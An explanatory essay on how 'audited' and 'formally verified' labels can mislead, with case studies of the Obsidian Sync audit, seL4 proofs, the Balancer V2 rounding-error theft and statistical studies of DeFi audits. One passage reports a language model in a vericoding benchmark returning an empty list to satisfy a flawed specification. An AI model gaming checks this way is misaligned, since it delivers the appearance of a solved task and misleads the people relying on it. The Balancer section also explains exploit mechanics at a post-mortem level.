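# Overconfidence from "Formally Verified" and "Audited" Labels

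## What an audit or a proof establishes and how a label can mislead

Software companies, and projects that run financial services on blockchains, often publish a label, which is a short claim or badge indicating that somebody has checked their product, such as "audited", "certified" or "formally verified". The work behind a label always has limits. For example, two people may have read one version of the code for a week, or a team may have proved some properties of some of the modules. The parts, versions, properties and threats that a check covered make up its scope, which a two-word label is too short to describe. People who see only the label may be overconfident, meaning that they trust the system more than the evidence supports.

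Financial auditors have known a version of this problem for half a century. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the global accountants' body ACCA, traces the phrase "expectation gap" to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, general counsel of an accounting firm. Liggio meant the difference between the performance that accountants expect and the performance that users of financial statements expect. The problem is more complicated in software because the labels rest on two different kinds of work, human review and mathematical proof, which leave different things out.

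### What an audit does

An audit is a review of a stated object by people, with or without tools, against a stated scope and at a stated time. The European Union's railway agency reprints the international standard definition in its glossary entry, ERA's *Audit*, which describes an independent, documented process of gathering evidence and judging the extent to which the object meets a set of criteria. The definition does not require a pass mark, and the auditor can come from inside the organization. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguishes a company's audit of itself from an audit of its suppliers and from certification by a third party, but all three count as audits.

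A recent audit of Obsidian Sync was limited in the usual ways. Sync is a paid service that keeps encrypted copies of users' notes from the Obsidian note-taking app on Obsidian's servers. Obsidian hired the security firm Trail of Bits, and *Obsidian Sync Security Assessment* (Doyle and Ilunga, 2025) describes the firm's work. The consultants reviewed one snapshot of the source code from 22 to 26 September 2025, spending two engineer-weeks in all and concentrating on the cryptography and the handling of keys. They did not comprehensively assess the rest of Sync's application security, the correctness of the synchronization algorithm or the wider Obsidian system.

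The auditors reported eleven findings, five of them high-severity. In one, Sync generated passwords and salts (random values mixed into a password before it becomes a key) with a random-number function weak enough that an attacker could recover encrypted files. After Obsidian made fixes, the auditors counted five findings resolved, three partly resolved and three unresolved, one of them high-severity. They also recommended a comprehensive application security review because they believed more issues might be present. According to a standard disclaimer, such projects are "time-boxed" and their findings should not be taken as a complete list.

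Obsidian's *Security* page reduces the forty-page report to the label "Audited by Trail of Bits", with a note that all findings "were addressed via remediations and disclosures validated by the auditors". The word "disclosures" covers the three unresolved findings, each of which *Obsidian Sync audits by Cure53 and Trail of Bits* (kepano, 2026) discussed openly on the company's blog. A Sync user's post the next day, *2026-05-14 Obsidian Sync Passes Cure53 and Trail of Bits Audits* (2026), described the audits as something Sync had passed, and its opening paragraph said the findings were addressed "via remediations", without mentioning disclosures. The post later explains two of the unresolved findings quite fairly, so its author was hardly deceived, but someone who read only the headline might have been.

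### What formal verification does

Formal verification replaces the reviewer's judgement with a mathematical proof that a model of a program meets a specification. The model describes mathematically how the program behaves, and the specification states precisely what the program is supposed to do. A person or a tool constructs the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows.

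A valid proof holds for every input that the specification admits, which no amount of testing can match. Its weak point is the specification. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *formal verification* in terms of a system satisfying its "desired properties, behavior, or specification", as if these were interchangeable, but they often differ.

Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that each item in the output be no larger than the item after it. A routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this specification, as does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. A proof that either routine meets the specification would be correct, but the routine would be useless for sorting. The specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, with every value occurring exactly as often as before.

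The permutation property is also harder to prove than sortedness. *The AutoProof Verifier (2015)* describes student teams who had to verify two sorting algorithms. Every team with a consistent specification proved that the output was sorted, but the permutation property gave the most trouble. Three teams wrote specifications that contradicted themselves, and a checker will accept a proof of anything from a contradiction.

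A language model has since found the empty-list trick unprompted. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was meant to describe a routine that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and it required a value to be in the result exactly when that value was in the input and occurred once in the result. An empty result satisfies the second condition because both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every value. The model submitted a program that returns the empty list, and the checker accepted it. Running the program once on a non-empty list would have exposed the problem.

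*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful specification as one that allows exactly the input–output pairs that the task's author intends to allow. If it also allows other pairs, it is too weak, and a wrong program can pass verification. If it excludes some intended pairs, it is too strong, and a correct program may fail. The researchers had six AI models write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, then ran the specifications against test cases, including inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions. The best model got 77.8% of the tasks right and the next best 57.8%. Models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. A language model that judged the specifications without running them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

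### The verification boundary and the trusted computing base

Even with a faithful specification, a proof seldom covers a whole product. The verification boundary separates the code that the proofs cover from the code that people trust without them. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) gives figures for HACL\*, a cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to build and that Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified source, which a compiler turns into 135,000 lines of lower-level code. It also has 1,800 lines of unverified stubs, which are platform-specific glue code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the stubs. This is a developer's recollection, not a full bug count, but it fits the idea that errors are concentrated in unverified code.

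The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a proof to hold in practice: the proof checker, compiler, runtime and hardware. A slide by ARM Research (2017) adds the specifications, which follows from the empty-list example. The phrase has an older, narrower sense in computer security. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* limits it to the mechanisms that enforce a security policy.

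Further proof can reduce how much users must take on trust. The 2009 proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, showed only that its C code matched its specification, so users still had to trust the compiler. A later proof covered the binary code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. seL4's developers still list hand-written assembly, boot code and cache handling among the parts where faults may remain. They also assume that the hardware works and exclude timing channels, through which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

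An assumption can also fail when nobody has noticed making it. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, recount that in November 2012 a team finished a proof that the seL4 kernel could prevent programs in separate partitions from passing information to each other. The proof took 3.5 person-years. Within a month after the team wrote up the proof's limits, Anna Lyons found a channel that let programs do so. The kernel did not clear a piece of the processor's internal state when it switched between programs. The mathematical model of the hardware omitted that state, so the theorem was still true of the model but did not rule out the leak on the real chip.

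*Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hülsing and Oliveira, 2024) explains that "formally verified" has several meanings even among cryptographers. It can refer to a proof that breaking a protocol is as hard as some well-studied mathematical problem. It can also mean that the code computes what its specification prescribes, or only that the code is free of memory errors, or that its running time does not depend on secrets. A library can have any one of these properties without the others, so code that computes every answer correctly may still leak the key through its timing.

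### Three questions about a label

Arguments about labels tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

1. Does the label describe the work correctly?
2. Does the work lower the risk?
3. Does the reader infer the right amount of safety?

Overconfidence is an error in what the reader concludes. A false label can cause it even when the reader reasons well, and so can an accurate label on worthless work. Even an accurate label on a careful audit will mislead readers who take "audited" to mean "safe". A fabricated label doesn't mislead readers who ignore labels. Readers can also make the opposite error and give good work too little credit.

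### A worked example

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw inside the scope of a standard audit and, independently, a 10% chance of one outside it. The audit catches 70% of the flaws inside its scope, and the auditor issues the label when the audit finds nothing.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such systems, 100 have a flaw in the audit's scope and 100 have one outside it. Ten have both, so 190 systems (19%) are flawed before the audit. The auditors catch 70 of the in-scope flaws and withhold the label from those systems. Of the 930 systems that get the label, 30 still have an in-scope flaw (3.2%) and 93 have an out-of-scope flaw (10%). Three have both, so 120 labeled systems (12.9%) are flawed.

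The label is informative, since it goes with a fall in risk of about a third. But a reader who takes it to mean "safe" is badly wrong, because roughly one labelled system in eight has a serious flaw. Most of the remaining risk lies in parts of the systems that the auditors didn't examine. Even if they had caught every flaw in scope, which is the best that a proof could do, 10% of labelled systems would still have a serious flaw.

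Companies usually repair what the auditors find and then publish the label. This barely changes the result: if every repair works, 127 of the 1,000 systems remain flawed. Adverse selection, in which less trustworthy firms seek a label more often when it is easy to get, could change the result much more, because the calculation assumes that audited and unaudited systems start out equally risky.

Now add behaviour. Someone who would put 1,000 dollars into an unaudited system, and would lose all of it if there is a flaw, has an expected loss of 190 dollars. With the label the expected loss on the same deposit is 129 dollars. If the label persuades this person to deposit more, the saving shrinks, and it disappears at a deposit of about 1,470 dollars, because 0.19 divided by 0.129 is about 1.47. Someone who doubles the deposit to 2,000 dollars has an expected loss of 258 dollars, more than without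 the label. (If only some flaws lead to losses, both figures shrink in proportion and the threshold stays where it is.)

A depositor who knows that the risk is 12.9% may reasonably cross the threshold, depositing more because the system is safer and accepting a larger expected loss for the sake of the return. The depositor is overconfident if the larger deposit rests on a belief that the risk is, say, 1%. They would then expect to lose $20 on a $2,000 deposit, when the expected loss is actually $258.

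### What would show overconfidence

Evidence of overconfidence has to compare what people believe or do with the actual risk. A study could ask users how likely a labelled system is to fail and compare their answers with the base rate of failure for all such systems. Or it could measure how much more money or private data people hand over when they see a label, or which precautions they drop, and compare that with the difference in losses between labelled and unlabelled systems.

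Failures alone cannot show that users were overconfident. In the example, 120 labelled systems are flawed even if every user knows the exact odds. When the exchange protocol Balancer V2 lost money through a rounding error that its audits and a proof had not covered, the loss showed a gap in the checks but not what depositors had believed. Users can also be overconfident when nothing fails. A user who thinks that "audited" means "safe" is overconfident in every case, including the 87% in which they come to no harm.

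Direct evidence about readers is harder to find. ACCA surveyed 11,000 members of the public in eleven countries, and 34% chose the correct description of an auditor's role, which is to give an opinion on whether the financial statements are true and fair and free of material mistakes. In the UK the figure was 25%, about what guessing among the four options would produce, though the options were similar enough to confuse a careful reader. A clearer sign of misunderstanding is that 55% agreed there would be no company failures if auditors did their job as they should, since an audit of accounts cannot prevent a company from failing. ACCA calls this kind of misunderstanding a knowledge gap, as distinct from the performance gap, where auditors fall short of their own standards. ACCA asked about auditors in general and did not ask respondents to estimate the risk of a particular audited company,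 so the survey shows that people misunderstand the work but not how far they over-trust its results.

The evidence is weaker for proofs. Murray and van Oorschot argue that non-experts take "proved secure" to mean secure against all possible attacks, whereas specialists mean secure against attacks that fit the model. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. The claim about non-experts is plausible, but their evidence for it is a February 2018 Google search that returned over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Such a count includes pages that say seL4 is not unhackable or bug free.

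## Balancer V2: audits and a proof that did not cover the rounding error

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange built from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets by fixed rules. Its second version, Balancer V2, had undergone both human audits and formal verification before attackers took more than $100 million from it on 3 November 2025. The firms that did the checks have since published their own accounts of what they examined, so we can work out which checks could have caught the flaw. Much less is known about what depositors thought the checks meant.

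### How the stable pools worked

On Balancer, people trade against pools of tokens that other users have deposited. Depositors receive pool tokens, which act as shares in the pool, and earn fees from the trades. A formula prices each trade from the pool's balances and is designed to keep constant the invariant, a measure of the pool's total value. The price of one share is the invariant divided by the number of shares outstanding (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025, *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*).

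Stable pools hold tokens that should trade at nearly equal value or at a known rate, such as ether and a token that represents ether earning interest. If one interest-bearing token is worth 1.058 ether, the contract multiplies amounts of that token by 1.058 before it applies the formula. This step is called scaling. The contract works only in whole units, so it has to round the result.

The rule of thumb is to round in the pool's favour, according to *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) by Certora, the firm that formally verified some of the pools. But Balancer's scaling function always rounded down. When a trader asked for an exact amount out of the pool, the pool therefore counted the withdrawal as slightly smaller than it was and charged too little for it. A comment in the code called the expected impact "minimal".

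The comment was right for ordinary trades. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work at the audit firm OpenZeppelin, use an example from the attack in which the rate was about 1.0581324. At that rate, 17 units scale to 17.988, and rounding down to 17 loses 0.988 of a unit, or about 5.5% of the correct amount. With 50 units, the loss is 0.907 of a unit, or only 1.7%. With 10^18 units, which make up one ether, the contract still loses less than one unit, a negligible error of less than one part in 10^18.

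Seventeen units of ether are worth practically nothing. To steal millions, the attackers needed a way to make a tiny trade affect the price of something large.

### How the attackers used the error

Two features of the pools helped the attackers. The exploited pools were "composable", meaning traders could swap a pool's own shares inside the pool as if they were another token. Balancer also let traders submit many swaps as one batch and settle only the net amounts at the end. A trader could therefore spend shares they did not have, as long as they got them back before the batch finished.

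The attackers first swapped borrowed shares for nearly all of a pool's other tokens, which pushed the balances down to around 100,000 units or less. They then repeated a cycle of three swaps:

1. The first swap brought the balance of one token down to a level where rounding would bite, such as 18 units.
2. The second took 17 of the 18 units at too low a price.
3. The third rebuilt the balance so that the cycle could start again.

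Rounding made the contract badly misprice the second swap. After scaling and rounding, the balance of 18 counts as 19 and the withdrawal counts as 17, leaving a remainder of 2. The correct remainder is one unit, scaled to 1.058. Because the formula makes a token much more expensive as it runs out, nearly doubling the remainder makes the price much too low.

Each cycle lowered the invariant, and with it the price of a share. Because that price is a ratio, a distortion in an almost empty pool also applied to the much larger number of shares the attackers had borrowed. They bought those shares back cheaply, settled the debt and kept the difference. Barda and colleagues found more than 65 small swaps in the main transaction, which took about $63 million from two pools.

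### How much the attackers took

Reports of the loss vary partly because they count different things. On the day of the hack, Bloomberg Law's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) put the loss at over $100 million and also cited an estimate of about $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. Balancer's later post-mortem put the theft at $121.1 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Totals of this size include losses at forks, which are other projects running copies of Balancer's code. *Balancer*, a reconstruction by the crypto-theft site Rekt, traced about $111 million, of which $93.4 million came from Balancer's own pools and about $18 million mostly from forks. Its explanation for the other $17 million of the $128 million estimate is a guess.

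The recovery figures are more misleading because they include money the attackers never had. AMBCrypto reported that $45.7 million had been "protected or recovered" and subtracted it from the total, leaving $75.4 million with the attackers. But $19.3 million of the $45.7 million was in pools that Balancer paused in time.

Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal to the community that governs Balancer, itemised about $8 million in rescued funds. StakeWise, which had issued some of the stolen tokens, used its emergency powers to retrieve $19.7 million worth of them. These two sums make up the total of roughly $28 million in The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* (2025). About $4.1 million of the $8 million came from pools that nobody had yet attacked, so rescuers intercepted or took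 back about $23.5 million.

Berachain, a blockchain whose exchange ran a fork of Balancer, separately recovered $12.86 million after its operators halted the entire chain. The net loss was therefore between $85 million and $105 million, depending on which gross figure is right and whether it includes Berachain. Balancer Labs, the company behind Balancer, announced in March 2026 that it was winding down, though the Balancer exchange was to continue (The Block, *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit*, 2026).

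### What the eleven reports covered

A figure often repeated after the theft is "eleven audits by four firms". Balancer's own list of V2 reports bears this out, with five by Trail of Bits, three by Certora, two by OpenZeppelin and one by ABDK. (The true number may be twelve, since Trail of Bits counts three reviews of its own in 2021 and Balancer lists two.)

The eleven reports are spread across all of V2, but only three cover the type of pool that the attackers exploited, the Composable Stable Pool, or its earlier version, the Stable Phantom Pool. The table combines Balancer's list with the later accounts by Brener and colleagues, Certora, and Trail of Bits (*Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*).

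| Firm | Date | Code version | Scope | Result, as it bears on the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin | Feb–Mar 2021 | Commit 1cb36eb | Vault, Weighted Pool, Stable Pool | Scaling function present, but harmless in these pools |
| Trail of Bits | Apr 2021 | Commit without the flaw | Vault, Weighted Pool, Stable Pool | Found other rounding errors and wrote guidance on rounding |
| Certora | Apr 2021 | Early V2 code | Vault | Did not cover the pools |
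| OpenZeppelin | Aug–Sep 2021 | Commit 7ff72a2 | Changes to Stable Pool and its mathematics | Pools with the flaw were out of scope |
| Trail of Bits | Oct 2021 | Contained the flaw | Linear Pool, Stable Phantom Pool | Reported the rounding, with "undetermined severity" |
| Trail of Bits | Sep 2022 | Contained the flaw | Composable Stable Pool, without the Stable Math library | Did not catch the flaw |
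| Certora | Jun–Sep 2022 | Commit af9e9eb | Composable Stable Pool and two related contracts | Proved two properties that the flaw does not violate |
| ABDK, Certora, Trail of Bits (two) | May 2022–May 2023 | Various | Timelock Authorizer (twice), Batch Relayer, Managed Pool | Did not cover the exploited pools |

The first row needs explaining because OpenZeppelin did review the function that always rounded down. At the time, scaling only corrected for differences in tokens' decimal places by multiplying by a power of ten, which leaves nothing to round. A code comment contained a warning that rounding errors would appear if a later contract redefined the scaling factors. Balancer's developers then redefined them to include exchange rates, which made the function unsafe even though its own code had not changed.

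The dangerous change was already in the repository during OpenZeppelin's second audit, although Brener and colleagues say that the vulnerable code arrived after the firm's audit had concluded. By their own dates, the first pool type with exchange rates in its scaling factors appeared on 16 July 2021, more than five weeks before the second audit began. Linear Pools followed on 1 September, during that audit, and only the Stable Phantom Pool, on 20 September, came after it. OpenZeppelin's auditors were working on neighbouring files, but its contract covered none of the three pool types, so its defence holds.

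Of the auditors, Trail of Bits came closest to catching the flaw exploited in 2025. In October 2021 it reported a rounding problem in how Linear Pools used Balancer's Stable Math library (TOB-BALANCER-004). It could not tell whether anyone could profit from the problem in those pools as configured, so it listed the severity as undetermined. It also recommended extensive fuzz testing, which runs code on huge numbers of inputs, to confirm that every operation rounded in the intended direction. Trail of Bits now says that the 2025 attackers used the same vulnerability.

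When the firm returned in September 2022 to review the Composable Stable Pool, the Stable Math library was explicitly out of scope. That only partly excuses missing the error, because the faulty rounding happens in the scaling function, which runs before the Stable Math code and may still have been in scope. But the review did exclude the code where a reviewer would have seen how a one-unit error affects the price.

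### Why the proof held during the theft

Certora's 2022 work combined a manual review by two researchers with automated proofs. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) describes the contracts as "correct with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written. Two properties were central to those rules:

- The sum of all users' share balances never exceeds the total supply of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

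Both can be true while thieves empty the pool. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens against 1,000 shares, so that a share is worth one token. An attacker borrows 900 shares within a batch and swaps them for 900 tokens, which leaves 100 tokens against 100 outstanding shares. Underpriced swaps then extract another 50 tokens, and the price of a share falls to half a token. The attacker buys back the 900 shares for 450 tokens, settles the debt and walks away with 500 tokens. (This ignores fees and the way that large trades move the price.)

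The depositors still own 1,000 shares, now backed by 500 tokens. The first property holds because nobody forged a share, so the depositors' balances still match the supply. The second property also holds. Composable pools start with a huge stock of shares already created, so the attacker can buy shares without new ones being created, and the attacker did pay tokens into the pool for them. The attacker paid too few tokens, but neither property requires a fair price.

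After the theft, Certora identified two more properties that would have exposed the error if checked. First, swapping one token for another and back should never return more than the trader started with. Second, no user's operation should reduce the value of a share. The example above breaks the second property, since a share's value falls from one token to half a token.

The specification was therefore too weak, like the sorting specification that accepted an empty list. But Certora might not have been able to prove or refute the missing properties in 2022, even if someone had thought of them. Its engineers had replaced the Stable Math functions with simplified abstractions to make the proofs manageable, and the company now concedes that such abstractions can hide small rounding errors that build up. Certora later checked a swap-and-return property for Balancer's third version on simplified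 pools, because the full calculations were too complex for its tool. The company says this check does not exclude every exploit.

### A failure of the checks or of the follow-up?

Trail of Bits explains its uncertainty in 2021 partly by the threats of the time. The biggest crypto thefts that year came from stolen keys, faulty access controls and compromised websites, and the industry did not regard rounding as a serious risk. This describes the industry fairly but is less convincing for Trail of Bits, whose auditors had found several rounding errors in Balancer that April and written an appendix on how to avoid them. They knew about this type of error but did not know that it could cause losses in the millions. OpenZeppelin's *Balancer Contracts Audit*, a review of Balancer's first version, had also reported rounding that did not always favour the pool and rated it low severity.

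That uncertainty should have ended in August 2023, when a researcher using the name GothicShanon89238 reported a way to drain Balancer's "boosted" pools, which were built on top of Linear Pools. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* describes the method, which closely resembles the 2025 attack. The attacker would borrow shares within a batch, use them to reduce a pool's balances almost to zero, make many exact-output swaps that exploited rounding, and then repay the shares at a lower price. In the key step, which is the 17-unit example with 1 in place of 17, one unit of a more valuable token cost only one unit of a less valuable one.

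Balancer paid a bounty of $1 million, and depositors withdrew most of the money at risk within 48 hours. Thieves still took about $2.1 million from Balancer and a fork called Beethoven X by a related method, according to BlockSec's *Tiny Rounding Down, Big Fund Losses* (2023). The episode showed that attackers could combine rounding, borrowed shares and nearly empty pools to steal funds. Two years later, attackers used the same combination to steal from Balancer's Composable Stable Pools.

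This makes a failure to follow up the most persuasive explanation for the loss, at least from August 2023 onwards. The case is weaker for the earlier period because Trail of Bits does not say what Balancer did with the 2021 recommendation. Balancer did apply the lesson to its third version, which uses an explicit rounding direction in every calculation and was not vulnerable.

Fixing the old pools would have been hard. According to Balancer's security documentation, the core V2 contracts cannot be changed after release, so users have to choose to move their money to new pools. Balancer could pause a pool only for a limited period after its launch, and SecurityWeek reported that the attack mainly hit older pools for which that period had expired. If Balancer's developers had found the flaw in, say, 2024, their best option for those pools would have been to persuade depositors to leave.

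The flaw was also hard to find for people who knew the history. In autumn 2024 Berachain hired reviewers from Spearbit, a network of freelance security researchers, to examine its fork of Balancer. 0xIcingdeath, Xiaoming90 and colleagues (2024), in *Bera Bex Security Review*, listed eight past problems in Balancer's code, including an incorrect rounding direction and an error that let attackers swap repeatedly for free tokens. They advised Berachain to document all eight. Their own ten findings were all low severity or informational, and they warned that their work "does not guarantee against a hack". A year later the rounding error put $12.86 million at risk on Berachain's exchange.

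Brener and colleagues conclude that projects should keep one auditor on a long-term contract, since several firms with separate scopes can lose track of how old code interacts with new code. The history of the scaling function fits this well. But OpenZeppelin sells such contracts, and Trail of Bits, which reviewed Balancer five times in nineteen months, missed the flaw when it returned in 2022. A long-term contract would have helped only if somebody had reopened the 2021 finding when the new pool was reviewed.

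### What Balancer told its users

In its code repository, Balancer lists the audit reports with a warning that "Audits are not a guarantee of correctness" and a note that developers changed some of the contracts after the audits. But on the *Audits* page of its general documentation, Balancer wrote that it had "completed full audits" with the four firms, and gave a table of scopes without the warning. "Full" is a questionable description of a review of the Composable Stable Pool that left out the Stable Math library. A depositor who read the table would have learned that two firms had examined this pool but not what they had left out.

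Other projects also cited Balancer's audits. Beethoven X told users on its security page that it ran Balancer's contracts "verbatim" and that these had completed "several full audits", though it also had its own audit from Trail of Bits. BurrBear's *Audits* likewise presented Balancer's reports as covering the code that BurrBear had copied. There is nothing wrong with this if the code is identical, but the copy then also has any flaws that the audits missed. Rekt put the 2025 loss at Beethoven X's exchange on the Optimism blockchain at about $1.3 million.

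DeFiSafety, which rates how well crypto projects document and test their work, reduced Balancer V2's record to a single score. Its June 2021 review, *Balancer Finance V2* (Nic, 2021), gave the protocol 100%. By November 2023 the score was 87%, after a five-point penalty for that August's thefts. DeFiSafety's *Balancer V2* (2023) called the incident "unforeseeable" and set the penalty to expire the following February. The known weakness would then stop counting against the score, even if no one had checked the remaining pools for it.

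Nobody appears to have asked depositors, before or after the theft, how safe they thought the pools were or whether the audits had influenced them, so it is unknown whether any of this made them overconfident. Xeonus and 0xDanko assert in their proposal, without evidence, that users "understand the inherent risks" of decentralised finance. The same proposal would require victims to release Balancer from liability before collecting rescued funds. The victims who replied argued about how they would claim their money and why certain pools had recovered nothing. None of them mentioned relying on an audit, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't, because the discussion was about compensation.

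The depositors' behavior is no more conclusive. Deposits fell by 46% within a day of the attack, from $626 million to $338 million by Rekt's figures, and part of that drop was the stolen money. Even someone who had fully understood the risk would withdraw from an exchange under attack. Some depositors were companies, such as Crypto.com and Ether.fi, which withdrew their money after Balancer paused the newer pools. They may have read the reports and accepted the remaining risk in return for the fees, or they may have relied on four well-known names without reading the reports.

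## Smart-contract audits in bulk: do audited protocols lose less?

The Balancer theft cannot show whether audits work in general, because thefts that audits prevent go unreported. Researchers have therefore compared large numbers of protocols (financial services built from smart contracts). An early comparison found that attackers hit audited protocols about a quarter as often as unaudited ones. A larger, more careful comparison found no reliable benefit from simply being audited, and some weaker evidence of a benefit from bug bounties and from audits by the biggest firms.

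### The base-rate error

Halborn, a firm that sells audits, reviewed the 100 largest hacks in decentralised finance (DeFi) from 2014 to 2024 and reported that only 20% of the hacked protocols had been audited. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) found that 105 of the 218 projects hacked between January 2022 and March 2026 (48%) had been audited. Halborn's figure seems to support audits, while Beyer's seems to count against them.

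Neither figure can support a conclusion without the base rate, which is the share of all protocols that have an audit. Halborn's 20% would mean that audits made no difference if 20% of all protocols had one, but that audited protocols were much safer if 80% did.

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) found that 46% of 4,108 protocols had hired an auditor before launch. At that base rate, Halborn's figure implies that audited protocols were hacked about 30% as often as unaudited ones, and Beyer's implies that they were hacked slightly more often. These comparisons are only illustrative, because the lists of hacks don't match the list of protocols. Halborn counted only the largest thefts, and 24 of Beyer's incidents were at centralised exchanges, which are ordinary companies that hold customers' coins.

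The share of hacked projects that had an audit also varies a lot from year to year. In Beyer's data, it was 70% in 2023 (37 of 53) and 29% in 2025 (17 of 59). Audits may have improved, or fewer projects may have bought one, but a list of hacks is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### A fourfold difference, without adjustment

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, listed 776 protocols on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains and checked which had been attacked by 30 April 2022. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.09%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.49%).

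In the same data, 41% of the 56 attacked protocols had an audit, compared with 73% of all the protocols, so audited protocols were underrepresented among those attacked. A list of hacks can mislead because it leaves out the second figure, without which the first looks like a poor record for audits.

Zhou and colleagues call their result a rough approximation because they could match only 56 protocols to attacks. With these counts, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the unaudited protocols' risk at 2.3 to 6.3 times that of the audited ones. A bigger concern than chance is that the comparison does not adjust for other ways the two groups may differ.

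The timing of the audit data could also bias the comparison, though the net direction is unknown. The researchers took each protocol's audit status from databases as they stood on 20 June 2022, after the attacks. A protocol that bought its first audit in response to a hack would count as audited, which makes audits look less effective than they are. But a protocol that survives has more time to buy an audit than one that closes after a hack, which makes audits look more effective.

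In *DeFi Auditing*, Feng, Hitsch and colleagues sorted attacks from the same four years by cause. "Third-party" problems, such as stolen keys, phishing and hidden backdoors, made up a larger share of the attacks on unaudited projects, which they credit to audits. A code review might catch a backdoor, but it can do little about phishing or a stolen key. If audits worked mainly by removing flaws in the code, problems like stolen keys should make up a larger share of the attacks on audited projects, but the share is smaller. A likelier explanation is that honest and careful teams protect their keys and also buy audits. In that case, part of the fourfold difference comes from the teams rather than the audits.

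Zhou and colleagues found no strong evidence that preventive defences, meaning a prior audit or an emergency pause button, reduced the harm once an attack had happened (p = 0.21). This doesn't contradict the fourfold difference, since an audit could make thefts rarer without making them smaller.

### Why audited protocols can look worse

Selection can also make audits look less effective than they are. Landsman and colleagues linked nearly 10,000 audit reports to protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025 and found that projects were more likely to hire an auditor if they held more money, ran on several blockchains or relied on outside price data. Each of these gives attackers more to steal or more ways in.

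A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that without an audit, 500 complex protocols each have a 10% chance of a hack and 500 simple ones each have a 2% chance, and that an audit halves the risk. If 80% of the complex protocols and 20% of the simple ones buy an audit, the 500 audited protocols still have more expected hacks (21) than the 500 unaudited ones (18).

(Complexity is a more innocent reason for buying a label than a wish to look trustworthy, which is the worry about TRUSTe's privacy seals for websites.)

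Landsman and colleagues used several methods to account for other differences between audited and unaudited protocols. The simplest is to control statistically for measured features such as size. Matching goes further by pairing each audited protocol with a similar unaudited one. Neither method can account for unmeasured differences, such as how careful the programmers were, so the researchers also used instrumental variables. This method relies on an outside event that made some protocols more or less likely to be audited but didn't otherwise affect whether they were hacked. Any later difference in hacks should then be due to the audit.

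| Comparison | Method | Result for the chance of a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Any audit or none | Controls only | Odds 36% higher with an audit, weak evidence |
| Any audit or none | Matching | Odds 16% higher with an audit, not significant |
| Any audit or none | Instrument: an FBI warning in August 2022 | Too imprecise to be useful |
| Top-tier or smaller auditor | Correction for which protocols get audits | No significant difference |
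| Top-tier or smaller auditor | Instrument: the release of ChatGPT | Lower with a top-tier auditor |
| Top-tier or smaller auditor | Instrument: the mix of blockchains at launch | Lower with a top-tier auditor |
| Bug bounty or none | Controls, then the release of ChatGPT | Lower with a bounty |

### How much the corrected results can bear

The matched comparison is the most informative result on whether having any audit helps. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 18% lower odds of a hack to 62% higher odds. If the matching made the two groups comparable, this rules out anything close to the fourfold benefit in the earlier data, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

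The FBI result adds very little. After the bureau advised investors to check that a protocol had at least one independent code audit, protocols governed by token-holder votes became more likely to buy one. But the standard error of the estimated effect on hacks is four times the estimate, so the result is compatible with audits being very helpful or very harmful. The evidence from Landsman and colleagues supports their statement that having any audit is not reliably associated with lower risk, but not the stronger claim in their abstract that audits on average do not reduce the likelihood of a breach.

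For top-tier auditors, only the instrumental-variable estimates are favourable. "Top-tier" here means the six firms with the largest market share: CertiK, PeckShield, Hacken, Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist. None of the four firms that audited Balancer V2 is among them. A depositor who took "top-tier" to mean the most respected firms would misread the finding.

The ChatGPT instrument assumes that teams with public code repositories could use the chatbot to review their own work, and so had less need for an expensive auditor. The method works only if ChatGPT did not change these teams' risk in any other way, which is hard to believe. It could have helped them fix bugs, which would lead the method to understate the benefit of a top-tier audit. It could also have helped attackers read the same public code, which would exaggerate the benefit.

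A more basic problem is that Landsman and colleagues use the same instrument to estimate both the effect of auditor choice and the effect of bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for the flaws they report. Each estimate assumes that ChatGPT affected hacks only through the factor being estimated. Both assumptions are false if auditor choice and bounties both affect hacks.

The size of the bounty estimate is suspicious too. It implies that a bounty cuts the chance of a hack over the next six months by 28 percentage points, but only 4% of protocols are hacked in their first six months. A simpler comparison of each protocol before and after it started a bounty gives a more believable reduction of 1.7 points. But the researchers also found that a hack makes a protocol 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to start a bounty within six months. Some protocols therefore started a bounty because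 they had been hacked, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute the hack-free period that followed to the bounty.

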